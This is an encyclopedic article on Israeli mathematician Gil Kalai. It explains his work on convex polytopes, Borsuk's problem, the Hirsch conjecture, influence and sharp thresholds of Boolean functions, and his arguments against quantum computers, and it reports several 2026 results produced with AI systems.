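# Gil Kalai: combinatorialist, blogger and quantum computing skeptic

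## Career, honours and work on convex sets

Gil Kalai (born 1955) is an Israeli mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He works in combinatorics, the mathematics of things that come in separate pieces. It covers questions such as how many ways ten guests can sit at a table, or which road networks still connect every town when one road closes. Outside that field, people know him mostly for arguing that quantum computers cannot work, and for his blog, *Combinatorics and more*. Mathematicians know him for theorems on convex polytopes and voting rules, and for the problems he poses or publicizes. Several of those problems were resolved in the second half of 2026, some by AI systems.

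Kalai took all his degrees at the Hebrew University. He told Mansour, in *Interview with Gil Kalai* (2022), that his early interests came from a first-year seminar on counting trees (networks without loops) and a second-year class on convexity. Micha Perles taught both and later supervised Kalai's master's degree and 1983 doctorate. Kalai then did postdoctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with Richard Stanley, who had applied algebra to combinatorics, as his host. He joined the Hebrew University faculty in 1985 and edited the *Israel Journal of Mathematics* from 1995 to 2001. He became an adjunct professor at Yale in 2004. In 2018 he became emeritus in Jerusalem and a professor of computer science at the Interdisciplinary Center in Herzliya, now called Reichman University.

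Kalai's web page lists both the Jerusalem and Herzliya affiliations. It is less clear whether he still holds the Yale post. Mansour describes it as continuing, but Kalai's page mentions Yale only in course and seminar listings from 2004 to 2007.

Kalai has won the Pólya Prize of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (1992), the Erdős Prize of the Israel Mathematical Society (1993), the Fulkerson Prize (1994) and the Rothschild Prize in mathematics (2012). The Fulkerson Prize is given for particular papers in discrete mathematics, and Kalai won it for progress on the Hirsch conjecture, a question about polytopes. He is a member of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities and of Academia Europaea, and the Hungarian Academy of Sciences elected him an honorary member in 2016. He gave a plenary lecture on noise and quantum computers at the 2018 International Congress of Mathematicians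 in Rio de Janeiro. The American Mathematical Society made him a fellow in its class of 2023 for his contributions to combinatorics and convexity and for explaining mathematics.

Kalai started with convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In an example from Scientific American, circles and pentagons are convex, but Pac-Man is not, because a line across his open mouth leaves his body. A convex polytope is a bounded solid with flat sides and no dents, in any number of dimensions. Its flat sides, called facets, have one dimension less than the polytope. A cube, for example, is a three-dimensional polytope with six square facets. The graph of a polytope consists of only its corners and edges, as in a wire model, so the cube's graph has 8 corners and 12 edges.

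### How often convex sets meet

Kalai became interested in theorems like Eduard Helly's through the convexity class. Helly's theorem applies to a finite family of convex sets in $d$-dimensional space. If every $d+1$ of the sets have a point in common, then some point belongs to all of them. On a line, the convex sets are intervals, like the times of visits to a café. If every two visits overlap, there is a moment when all the visitors are there.

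Meir Katchalski and Perles studied families of convex sets in which only some of the sets meet. They conjectured the maximum number of groups of sets that can each have a common point, given that no point lies in too many sets. Kalai proved this in his doctoral work, and Jürgen Eckhoff proved it independently.

The proof for the line is short. Suppose four guests visit the café and no three are ever there together. Then at most three of the six pairs of guests can meet. The first guest to arrive finds nobody there, and each of the other three finds at most one person, since finding two would put three in the café together. The maximum is reached if one guest stays all day while the others come and go one at a time. With $n$ guests and never more than $r+1$ present, the same argument gives at most $\binom{r}{2}+r(n-r)$ meeting pairs, and this maximum is reached when $r$ guests stay all day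 and the others come one at a time.

In higher dimensions there is no order of arrival to lean on, but the extreme case has the same shape. If no $d+r+1$ of the $n$ convex sets share a point, the number of groups of $k$ sets that do share one is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n-r}{j}\binom{r}{k-j}.$$

This is the count for $r$ copies of the whole space together with $n-r$ hyperplanes (flat sheets with one dimension less than the space) in general position. Kalai developed the algebraic method of his proof into a theory called algebraic shifting, which replaces a complicated structure with a simpler one that has the same number of faces of each dimension.

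The theorem also gives the best possible version of a weaker Helly theorem, which assumes only that a fraction of the groups meet. For example, if half of all pairs among a large number of café visits overlap, then at some moment at least about 29% ($1-\sqrt{1/2}$) of the guests are present.

### Borsuk's question

In 1933 the Polish mathematician Karol Borsuk asked whether every set of diameter 1 in $d$ dimensions can be cut into $d+1$ parts of smaller diameter. The diameter of a set here is the largest distance between two of its points. For a square that is the diagonal and for an equilateral triangle the side, as Atractor's *The Borsuk problem* illustrates. (In the Hirsch conjecture, the diameter of a polytope is instead a number of edges.)

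Fewer than $d+1$ parts are not always enough, because the regular simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space) has $d+1$ corners all at distance 1 from one another, and no two of them can go in the same part. In the plane, three parts are always enough. Kalai's survey *Some old and new problems in combinatorial geometry I* (2015) traces this to a 1906 result that every plane set of diameter 1 fits inside a regular hexagon whose opposite sides are 1 apart. Three cuts from the centre to alternate sides divide the hexagon into pieces of diameter $\sqrt{3}/2$, about 0.87. $d+1$ parts are also enough in three dimensions, and in every dimension for convex bodies that are smooth or centrally symmetric. Kahn and Kalai's three-page paper *A counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture* (1993) refuted the conjecture that $d+1$ parts are enough for every set in every dimension. They wrote that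 the conjecture "seems to have been believed generally".

David Larman had already restated a special case of the conjecture in terms of finite sets. A point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 can represent a subset of a list, and two subsets of the same size lie far apart when they share few members. *what is the object* (2012), a post on the computer science blog Gödel's Lost Letter, credits this kind of restatement with leading Jeff Kahn and Kalai, who knew finite sets well, to suspect that the conjecture was false.

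Their construction can be described using all the ways to split $m$ people into two teams of equal size, where $m$ is a multiple of four. Each split gives a point with one coordinate for each pair of people, $m(m-1)/2$ in all. A coordinate is 1 if the pair is on opposite teams and 0 if the pair is on the same team. Every point has the same number of 1s, so the points lie in a flat slice of the space with one dimension fewer.

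Two of these points are farthest apart when the two splits cross evenly, meaning that each team of one split divides half and half between the teams of the other. A part of smaller diameter therefore cannot contain two splits that cross evenly. Peter Frankl and Richard Wilson had proved in 1981 that a family with no two such splits has at most $2\binom{m-1}{m/4-1}$ members when $m/4$ is a power of a prime. Dividing the total number of splits, $\frac{1}{2}\binom{m}{m/2}$, by this bound gives a minimum number of parts. With 128 people, the points lie in 8,127 dimensions, so 8,128 parts would be enough under Borsuk's conjecture, but the division gives a minimum of about 16 million.

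Kahn and Kalai showed that Borsuk's conjecture was wrong by a wide margin, since for large $d$ some sets need at least $1.2^{\sqrt{d}}$ parts, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of $d$. Oded Schramm, once Kalai's master's student, had proved in 1988 that roughly $1.23^d$ parts are enough. These bounds are far apart, and in *Some old and new problems in combinatorics and geometry*, Kalai (2013) asked whether the true number is exponential in $d$. MathWorld's entry *Borsuk's Conjecture*, which includes work from November 2026, still gives a lower bound exponential only in $\sqrt{d}$.

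Kahn and Kalai also stated that the conjecture fails in dimension 1,325, which comes from taking 52 people. This is correct, though for some years it looked like a mistake. Bernulf Weissbach pointed out in 2000 that their formula yields only 781 parts for 52 people, while a counterexample needs at least 1,327. Working from a remark by William Kretschmer, Jenrich (2018) showed in *On the counterexamples to Borsuk's conjecture by Kahn and Kalai* that the formula's result can be doubled to 1,562. Each split consists of two teams, and including both in the Frankl–Wilson count halves the number of splits a part can hold.

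Other mathematicians lowered the dimension of the counterexample to 946 in 1994 and to 298 by 2003. Andriy Bondarenko then disproved the conjecture in 65 dimensions with a set of 416 points that have only two different distances between them. In *A 64-dimensional counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture* (2014), Thomas Jenrich and Andries Brouwer picked out 352 of these points that form a counterexample in 64 dimensions, which remained the lowest known dimension for twelve years.

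Jenrich and Brouwer's analysis had also produced a set of 320 points in 63 dimensions, and no part of smaller diameter can contain more than five of them. Borsuk's conjecture allows 64 parts, which could therefore hold at most 320 points. *An AI-Generated Counterexample to Borsuk's Problem in Dimension 63* (2026) adds one point while keeping the limit of five, so the set needs at least 65 parts. Yibo Ji submitted the paper but does not want to count as its author, and attributes the example and proof entirely to the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. MathWorld credits a 63-dimensional example of the same size to M. Grinsztajn, with help from GPT-5.5 Pro.

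The dimension then fell from 63 to 9. OpenAI's counterexample, produced by an internal model and dated 23 September 2026, uses the lines through the origin of four-dimensional space. Each line is represented as a point by the symmetric 4×4 matrix that projects onto it. Because the diagonal entries of such a matrix add up to 1, nine coordinates are enough to describe it. Two points are farthest apart when their lines are perpendicular. OpenAI proved that ten parts of smaller diameter cannot cover all the points, and supplied the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MathWorld reports that an independent check of the Lean proof succeeded.

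The question is open in dimensions 4 to 8. In dimension 4 the answer is five or six, because some sets need five parts and a bound that A. Tolmachev published in November 2026 shows that six are always enough.

Kalai's survey also asked whether finite sets can need as many parts as infinite ones, and he knew of no reduction from one case to the other. OpenAI's set needs at least eleven parts of smaller diameter, but Voronov (2026) reports in *A counterexample to Gale's conjecture in $\mathbb{R}^3$* that any finite selection of the set's points splits into eight. The smallest dimension with a known finite counterexample is therefore still 63. Nobody knows whether the gap between dimensions 9 and 63 is real or only reflects where people have searched for counterexamples.

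### Counting the faces of symmetric polytopes

In 1989 Kalai made his most familiar conjecture about polytopes, that every centrally symmetric polytope in $d$ dimensions has at least $3^d$ faces. A polytope is centrally symmetric if, for each of its points, it also contains the opposite point through the centre. The faces of a polytope are its corners, its edges and so on up through its facets, and the polytope itself.

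A square has 9 faces: 4 corners, 4 edges and the square itself. A cube has $8+12+6+1=27$. In general, a $d$-dimensional cube has $3^d$ faces, because each coordinate can be fixed at its low end, fixed at its high end or left free, and each combination of choices gives a different face. The octahedron also has 27 faces. The bound fails without central symmetry, because a triangle has only 7 faces and a tetrahedron only 15.

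This was the weakest of three conjectures that Kalai proposed together, and the only one that has not been disproved. The strongest is false in every dimension from 4 up, and the middle one in every dimension from 5 up. Weisstein, in *Kalai's 3^d Conjecture*, lists the $3^d$ bound as known up to dimension 4 and for several special classes in higher dimensions. In the newest result listed, from August 2026, Chambers and Portnoy proved the bound for polytopes with $d$ mutually perpendicular mirror planes (*A Note on Kalai's $3^d$ Conjecture*, 2026). *Kalai's $3^d$ conjecture for unconditional and locally anti-blocking polytopes* (2023) had already proved the same case by a different method, along with a wider class of polytopes that need not be centrally symmetric. Weisstein lists no proof for symmetric polytopes in general in dimension 5 or above.

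A companion conjecture was settled in October 2026. A flag of a polytope is a chain of faces that starts with a corner, then an edge through that corner, then a two-dimensional face containing that edge, and so on up to the polytope itself. Kalai conjectured that a $d$-dimensional centrally symmetric polytope has at least $2^d d!$ flags, which is the number for the cube (8 for a square, 48 for an ordinary cube). Winter (2026), in *A relation between Mahler volume and flag number for convex polytopes*, derived this from Kurt Mahler's much older conjecture. Mahler predicted that the volume of a symmetric body multiplied by the volume of its polar, a companion body that shrinks as the first one grows, is at least $4^d/d!$. Winter proved that for a symmetric polytope this product is at most $2^d/(d!)^2$ times the number of flags, which combines with Mahler's bound to give Kalai's. The proof cuts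 the two bodies into matching pieces, sorts the pieces into one class per flag, and shows that no class can take up more than a fixed volume.

In the plane, Winter's factor is 1. A square of side 2 has area 4, and its polar has area 2. Their product, 8, equals both Mahler's minimum and the square's number of flags. In dimension $d$, the two inequalities together give $2^d d!$.

OpenAI had announced a proof of Mahler's conjecture on 6 October, two days before the date on Winter's paper. The proof came with a Lean formalization of the symmetric case, as *What the Machine Invented* (2026) also records. Winter needs only that case, so Kalai's flag conjecture is now a theorem. The $3^d$ conjecture does not follow, because many flags can pass through the same face, so a polytope with enough flags might still have too few faces.

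## The Hirsch conjecture and sharp thresholds

Kalai's most influential work on polytopes is about how far apart their corners can be, a question that came out of linear programming. A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear quantity, such as a factory's profit, under linear limits on things like labour and steel. Each limit removes the part of space on one side of a flat boundary. If the part that remains is bounded, it is a convex polytope with at most one facet per limit, and the best value occurs at a corner.

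The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at a corner of the polytope and repeatedly moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better value, until no neighbour is better. Versions of the method differ in how they choose among the improving edges. If the starting corner is 50 edges from the best one, every version needs at least 50 steps. The diameter of the polytope therefore limits how fast any version can be in the worst case.

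### Hirsch's formula and its failure

In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a $d$-dimensional polytope with $n$ facets has diameter at most $n-d$. A 3-dimensional cube attains this bound, since it has 6 facets and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart.

Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010) with a 43-dimensional polytope that has 86 facets. He started from a five-dimensional polytope with 48 facets and two special corners, six edges apart, such that every facet contains exactly one of them. He then showed how to add one dimension and one facet at a time, each time moving the two corners at least one edge farther apart. After 38 steps the corners are at least 44 edges apart, but the conjecture allows at most 43.

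Later counterexamples are smaller, and Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* gives 19 as the lowest dimension with a known one and lists dimension 4 as unsolved. These examples exceed Hirsch's formula by only about 5%, so a slightly weaker formula could still have been true. In 2010 Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which was that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in $n$ and $d$. The optimization researcher Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes the field as divided, with most people unwilling to bet either way.

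### The Kalai–Kleitman bound

In 1992 Kalai and Daniel Kleitman proved an upper bound on $\Delta(d,n)$, the largest diameter of a $d$-dimensional polytope with $n$ facets. The bound is not polynomial but comes fairly close. The definition of $\Delta$ also includes unbounded polyhedra, because the proof needs them.

Given two corners $u$ and $v$, let $k$ be the largest number for which at most half of the facets contain a corner within $k$ edges of $u$, and let $l$ be the corresponding number for $v$. More than half of the facets then contain a corner within $k+1$ edges of $u$, and more than half contain a corner within $l+1$ edges of $v$, so at least one facet $F$ contains both.

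This gives a route from $u$ to $v$ through $F$. Reaching $F$ takes at most $k+1$ edges from $u$ and at most $l+1$ from $v$. The facet $F$ is a solid of dimension $d-1$ with at most $n-1$ facets, so crossing it takes at most $\Delta(d-1,n-1)$ edges.

To bound $k$, remove every facet that is not on $u$'s list after $k$ steps. The remaining facets, at most $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ of them, enclose a larger solid. A corner that was $k$ edges from $u$ is still $k$ edges away in this larger solid. Any shortcut would have to leave the original polytope through a removed facet, but then the exploration would have met that facet within $k$ steps and put it on the list. So $k$ is at most $\Delta(d,\lfloor n/2\rfloor)$, and the same goes for $l$. Altogether,

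$$\Delta(d,n)\le \Delta(d-1,n-1)+2\Delta(d,\lfloor n/2\rfloor)+2.$$

Applying the inequality to its own first term, one dimension at a time, produces about $d$ copies of the halved term. The bound for $n$ facets is therefore about $2d$ times the bound for $n/2$ facets. The number of facets can be halved about $\log_2 n$ times, which gives a factor of $(2d)^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 d+1}$. With the leftover terms included, the bound is $n^{\log_2 d+2}$.

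David Larman had proved in 1970 that the diameter is at most $2^{d-3}n$. In small cases, his bound is much lower than Kalai and Kleitman's. For 20 facets in 10 dimensions, his is 2,560 and theirs is about 8.4 million. But for 200 facets in 100 dimensions, his is about $3\times10^{31}$ and theirs is about $8\times10^{19}$. Michael Todd later refined their argument to get $(n-d)^{\log_2 d}$, or about 2,100 in the smaller case. All of these bounds are far above the values Hirsch conjectured, 10 and 100.

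The proof uses very little geometry, which makes it general but also limits it. *Polyhedral graph abstractions and an approach to the Linear Hirsch Conjecture* (2011) notes that the same bound holds for a wider class of abstract objects, some of which have diameters that grow faster than linearly. It also constructs objects that satisfy weaker conditions and whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. This was some evidence against the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, but the objects were not polytopes, and polytopes might have had extra structure that kept their corners close together.

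### A random walk to the best corner

A short route between two corners helps the simplex method only if the method can find it. For nearly every well-studied rule for choosing edges, researchers have found linear programs on which the method takes more than polynomially many steps.

In 1992 Kalai found a randomized rule with a much better guarantee. From the current corner, the algorithm picks at random one of the $d$ facets that meet there, uses the same procedure inside that facet to find its best corner, and then leaves the facet along an improving edge. Since the value only goes up, the algorithm never returns to a facet whose best corner is no better than the one it just left. The random pick is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of the $d$ facets by their best values, so one round rules out about half of them on average.

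The expected number of steps is subexponential, with an exponent that grows roughly as the square root of the problem's size rather than in proportion to it. Jiří Matoušek, Micha Sharir and Emo Welzl independently found a closely related algorithm the same year. Later work has improved the bound, but it is still subexponential.

### The disproof of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released "Superpolynomial graph diameter of simple polytopes", which disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. An internal AI model produced the disproof, which has a Lean certificate. A $d$-dimensional polytope is simple if exactly $d$ facets meet at each corner, as in a cube. OpenAI constructed simple polytopes with $n$ facets whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, although their dimension grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False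 and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) states the theorem for polytopes with twice as many facets as dimensions, as in Santos's example.

The result also holds when a single step may go from a corner to any other corner of the same low-dimensional face, for example straight across a polygon. According to Huiberts, the diameter still grows faster than every polynomial, even if the dimension of the faces grows slowly with $n$.

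The largest possible diameter grows faster than any polynomial, but the Kalai–Kleitman bound still limits it to $n^{\log_2 d+2}$. Any construction that shows this growth must use increasing dimensions, because Larman's bound is linear in $n$ when the dimension is fixed.

The disproof rules out a polynomial worst-case guarantee for any version of the simplex method that walks along edges from one exact corner to the next. A cleverer rule for choosing edges cannot help, because even the shortest route is too long. The practical effect is small. Huiberts cites an AI system's figure of $10^{10^{19}}$ for the dimension of the smallest polytope in the construction. Real software also departs from the textbook method, for instance by shifting the limits slightly before it starts. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with such shifts can run in polynomial time.

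Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, proved a polynomial bound on the number of steps needed to walk between vertices when the walk can cut through the interior. Each step must follow a direction that some edge would have if the polyhedron's constraints were shifted.

With the disproof, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves linear programs in strongly polynomial time. The number of arithmetic operations it needs is at most a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints, however many digits the data have. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method had a weaker guarantee, under which the number of operations can also grow with the number of digits. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list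 of great open problems.

The two results are compatible because the diameter only limits algorithms that walk along edges. The ellipsoid method, for example, closes in on the answer with a series of shrinking ellipsoids instead of moving from corner to corner. Together, the results imply that no algorithm that walks along edges can match the new guarantee.

### How much one vote matters

Kalai's other main subject is Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes/no inputs into one yes/no output. He told Mansour that he began working on them when Nati Linial got him to join Linial and Jeff Kahn on a single problem about influence, the probability that changing one input changes the output when the other inputs are random.

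In a majority vote among 101 people, one voter can change the outcome only if the other 100 split evenly, which has a probability of about 8%. This probability is called the voter's influence, and with $n$ voters it is about $0.8/\sqrt n$. Some other rules give each voter less influence. If yes and no are equally likely outcomes, the average influence is at least $1/n$, so it was natural to ask whether every voter's influence could be as small as a constant times $1/n$.

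Michael Ben-Or and Linial's "tribes" function comes close. If 7,090 voters are divided into 709 tribes of ten, the result is yes when at least one tribe votes yes unanimously. The chance of a yes is almost exactly one half. A voter can change the result only if the other nine members of the tribe all vote yes, which has probability 1/512, and no other tribe votes yes unanimously, which has probability about 1/2. Each voter's influence is therefore about 0.1%, compared with about 0.9% under majority rule, but this is still about seven times $1/n$.

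Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that no rule can do much better than tribes. If the output is yes with probability $p$, some input has influence at least

$$c\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\log n}{n},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the rule.

Their proof brought Fourier analysis to the problem. If yes is 1 and no is −1, every Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, with one product for each set of inputs. The majority of three votes, for example, is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for picking a set at random. The influence of an input is the probability that the random set contains it, and the sum of the influences is the set's average size. For the majority of three, each of four sets has probability 1/4. Three of them have one member and the other has three, so the average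 size is 1.5, and each voter's influence is 1/2.

Now suppose that every influence is far below $\log n/n$, so that each input rarely matters. The hypercontractive inequality shows that a function that is rarely nonzero puts little of its weight on small sets. Apart from the empty set, most of the weight must therefore be on sets with at least a constant times $\log n$ members. The influences then add up to at least a constant times $\log n$, so one of them must be at least a constant times $\log n/n$, which contradicts the assumption.

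### Why graph properties appear suddenly

In 1996 Ehud Friedgut and Kalai used this kind of result to prove that every monotone property of random graphs has a sharp threshold. In these graphs, each pair of $N$ points is linked independently with probability $p$. A property is monotone if adding links can never destroy it, as with "every point can reach every other". The threshold is sharp because, as $p$ increases, the probability of the property goes from near 0 to near 1 within a window whose width is at most a constant divided by $\log N$.

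The inputs here are the pairs of points, and each input is yes if the pair is joined. A small increase in $p$ can change the outcome only through decisive pairs, so the probability of the property rises at a rate equal to the sum of the influences. A graph property does not depend on how the points are labelled, so all pairs have the same influence. The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem gives a lower bound on the largest influence, so here the bound applies to every pair. (The proof needs a version of the theorem for inputs that are not equally likely to be yes or no.) If the property has probability $\mu$, this probability therefore rises at a rate of at least a constant times $\mu(1-\mu)\log N$, which is fast enough to go from 1% to 99% within the window.

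The theorem measures the window on the scale from 0 to 1, so it is weak for properties that already appear at very small $p$. For example, when $p=c/N$ and $N$ is large, the probability that the network contains a triangle is about $1-e^{-c^3/6}$, which is 15% for $c=1$ and 99% for $c=3$. The window is tiny, but $p$ has to triple to cross it. Jean Bourgain and Kalai later improved the general bound on the window's width to nearly $1/(\log N)^2$.

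Kahn and Kalai also asked where the threshold is. Their expectation-threshold conjecture starts from an easy way to show that a property is unlikely. For example, if the expected number of Hamiltonian cycles (closed tours that visit every point once) in a random network is below 1/2, the probability of having one is also below 1/2. The same argument works for any list of sets of links such that every network with the property contains at least one set on the list. The expectation threshold $q$ is the largest link probability $p$ at which some such list has an expected number of at most 1/2 sets whose links are all present. The true threshold, where the property has probability 1/2, cannot be lower than $q$.

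The conjecture was that the true threshold is at most a constant times $q\log\ell$, where $\ell$ is the size of the largest minimal set of links that guarantees the property. For Hamiltonian cycles, $\ell$ is $N$. The expected number of these cycles reaches 1 near $p=e/N$, but at that probability many points still have no links. The actual threshold is near $\ln N/N$, so the logarithm is necessary. With a million points, $e/N$ is about 2.7 in a million and the actual threshold is about 13.8 in a million.

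Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham proved the conjecture in 2022 with a short argument. They add random links in batches and, after each batch, find the smallest sets of links still needed to complete the property. If these sets stay large, they are few enough to go on a list with a small expected count. Otherwise, their maximum size shrinks by a constant factor. After about $\log\ell$ batches, either nothing is missing or the lists together imply that $p$ was no higher than $q$.

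A second conjecture by Kahn and Kalai is about estimating the threshold for containing a particular graph from only the expected numbers of copies of its parts. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a paper titled "The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture with an edge-count bound". OpenAI has formalized only part of the collection in Lean, and warns that some of the rest "could have issues".

### The entropy–influence conjecture

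Friedgut and Kalai's 1996 paper also contains a conjecture that is still open. It compares the average size of the random set from the Fourier expansion with the set's entropy, the average number of bits of information needed to specify it. The conjecture is that for some constant $C$, every Boolean function satisfies

$$\sum_S \hat f(S)^2\log_2\frac{1}{\hat f(S)^2}\;\le\; C\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2,$$

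where $\hat f(S)$ is the weight of the set $S$. The left side is the entropy and the right side is $C$ times the total influence. For the majority of three, with four equally likely sets, the entropy is 2 bits and the total influence is 1.5. A function that only records whether the number of no votes is odd has all its weight on one set, so its entropy is 0, while its total influence is $n$.

The conjecture would imply the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem and narrow the window for graph properties to a constant divided by $(\log N)^2$. It would also help where earlier methods fail. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019) observe in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* that the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem becomes useless once the total influence grows faster than $\log n$. They came close to the conjecture by proving a version in which a set of size $s$ counts as $s\log(s+1)$ instead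 of $s$.

*Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions* (Shmalo, October 2026) proved the conjecture for all weighted majority votes, with a constant below 8.937. Other researchers had claimed this case but removed the claim from their paper in 2018. Shmalo orders the voters by weight, fixes the votes of everyone lighter than a given voter, and considers the patterns of heavier votes that leave that voter decisive. Changing a heavier vote from no to yes adds at least as much weight to the yes side as changing the given voter's own, so no decisive pattern can be turned into another just by adding yes votes. With $q$ heavier voters, at most a fraction $1/\sqrt{q+1}$ of all patterns can be decisive. It follows that a random set containing a light voter usually contains a fair share of the heavier ones too, which makes the set more predictable and keeps its entropy low.

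The general conjecture was still open in November 2026, when Paraashar and Saurabh (2026) proved a different general bound in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations*: the entropy is at most a constant times the number of inputs that a randomized procedure must read to compute the function with error at most 1/3. This number can be much larger than the total influence, so the bound does not imply the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, its constant must be greater than 6.45, because Rani Hod constructed functions that rule out anything smaller.

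## The dispute over whether quantum computers can work

Kalai's doubts about quantum computers grew out of his work on Boolean functions. An ordinary computer works with bits, each 0 or 1, while a quantum computer works with qubits. Describing the state of $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ numbers, one for each string of $n$ bits. Measuring the qubits produces one of these strings at random, with probabilities that depend on the numbers. Stray heat, imperfect control and other noise disturb the qubits. Quantum error correction encodes one reliable "logical" qubit in many unreliable physical ones, so the machine can find and undo errors. A quantum device achieves quantum advantage (an older name is quantum supremacy) when it does a computation that ordinary computers cannot do in reasonable time. Factoring large numbers with Peter Shor's 1994 method would be an example, but it needs a large error-corrected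 machine.

Kalai thinks nobody will ever build a working quantum computer. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Argument Against Quantum Computers* (2018), he took up the question after the physicist Michel Devoret lectured at Yale in 2002. Kalai had expected the lectures to give the skeptical side more attention. His first paper on the subject followed in 2005.

### From voting to noise

In 1999 Itai Benjamini, Kalai and Oded Schramm introduced noise sensitivity, the tendency of a function's output to become unpredictable when a small random share of its inputs changes. Suppose that millions of people vote at random and the counting machines misrecord 1% of the votes. Under majority rule, the wrong side wins about 6% of the time. Suppose instead that 14 million voters are split into groups of three, each group decides by majority, and the groups' decisions are combined in threes the same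 way, for 15 levels in total. Each of the lower levels multiplies the chance of a wrong decision by about 1.5, and the final result is wrong about 43% of the time, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

The Fourier expansion explains the difference. If each input flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the noise multiplies the contribution of a product of $k$ inputs by $(1-2\varepsilon)^k$. With 1% noise, the contribution of a single input shrinks by 2% and that of a product of 100 inputs shrinks by 87%. The noise leaves mostly a polynomial of low degree, meaning a sum of products of only a few inputs each. Majority rule has much of its weight on such products, while the 15-level vote has most of its weight on products of many inputs.

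### Why small devices might be too weak

Kalai applied this idea to quantum devices in a 2014 paper with Guy Kindler on BosonSampling, a proposal by Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov. In BosonSampling, an experimenter sends identical photons through a network of optical parts and records where they come out. Strong theoretical evidence suggests that no ordinary computer can efficiently reproduce the ideal statistics. Kalai and Kindler argued that at a constant noise level the high-degree terms become negligible, and an ordinary computer can handle the remaining low-degree polynomial. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), Kalai extends this argument to all noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) devices, which have tens or hundreds of qubits and no full error correction. He also cites later work by others, including a 2022 algorithm by Dorit Aharonov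 and colleagues that efficiently simulates a broad class of random quantum circuits with constant noise.

Kalai extends this argument to error correction. Engineers have to build the first good logical qubits out of NISQ devices, and he argues in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019) that noise low enough for good error correction would already be low enough for quantum advantage. If NISQ devices cannot reach quantum advantage, the easier goal, they cannot reach good error correction, and efforts to reduce noise must fail before it is low enough for either.

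An obvious objection is that ordinary computers also have noisy parts. Kalai answers that ordinary error correction only has to copy a bit several times and take the majority, which low-degree polynomials can do. As far as anyone knows, such polynomials cannot do quantum error correction.

The argument requires no change to quantum mechanics and no unusual noise. Its weak point, which Kalai acknowledges in *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will* (2022), is the step from an asymptotic theorem to a claim about engineering. The theorem covers what happens when the noise level is fixed and the number of qubits grows, so it does not show that engineers cannot make the noise low enough for a device of a given size. For example, if each gate (a single operation on one or two qubits) has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a circuit with 100 gates runs without any error about 90% of the time.

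### The conjecture about correlated errors

Kalai's older argument, from 2005 to 2013, does assume unusual noise. Two qubits are entangled if their joint state does not split into a separate state for each. A gate that entangles two qubits has some probability $t$ of failing in a way that completely randomizes both qubits' states. Kalai conjectures that every strongly entangled pair of physical qubits has such joint errors at a rate close to $t$, even if no gate acted on the two together.

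For example, one gate can link qubit A to qubit B, and another can link B to C. Measuring B in the right way then leaves A and C entangled. In standard noise models, a joint error on A and C requires both gates to fail, which has probability $t^2$ if each gate fails with probability $t$. With $t=0.5\%$, that is one in 40,000, but Kalai predicts a probability near one in 200.

If errors affected pairs of qubits together, they would also occur in large bursts. In Kalai's simple model, each qubit fails with probability $2t/3$ and each pair fails together with probability $t/3$. He proves that in a large machine, the probability that at least a third of the qubits fail at once is at least about $t/6$. With $t=0.5\%$, that is about once in 1,200 rounds. Independent errors at the same rate would almost never cause so many simultaneous failures, and no error-correcting code can correct that many.

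Kalai says he reverse-engineered the conjecture by asking what kind of noise would defeat error correction. He does not think it should change anyone's mind without experimental support, but he considers the argument he made with Kindler a strong reason for doubt.

### The threshold theorem and the debate with Harrow

The main reason for optimism is the threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the late 1990s. If the error rate per operation is below a certain constant, and errors on different qubits are close to independent, then error correction can make a computation of any length as reliable as desired. The surface code does this by storing a logical qubit in a $d\times d$ grid of physical qubits, so that corrupting the logical qubit takes about $d/2$ errors in the wrong places. Below the threshold, the chance of this falls exponentially as $d$, the code's distance, grows. Increasing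 the distance tenfold requires about a hundred times as many qubits, which is demanding but not impossible.

The physicist Aram Harrow defended this position against Kalai in a debate that began in January 2012 on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter. Harrow and most experts see no law of physics that would keep engineers from getting below the threshold. Aaronson goes further in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, writing that, given what physicists know, the impossibility of large quantum computers would be "shocking and revolutionary".

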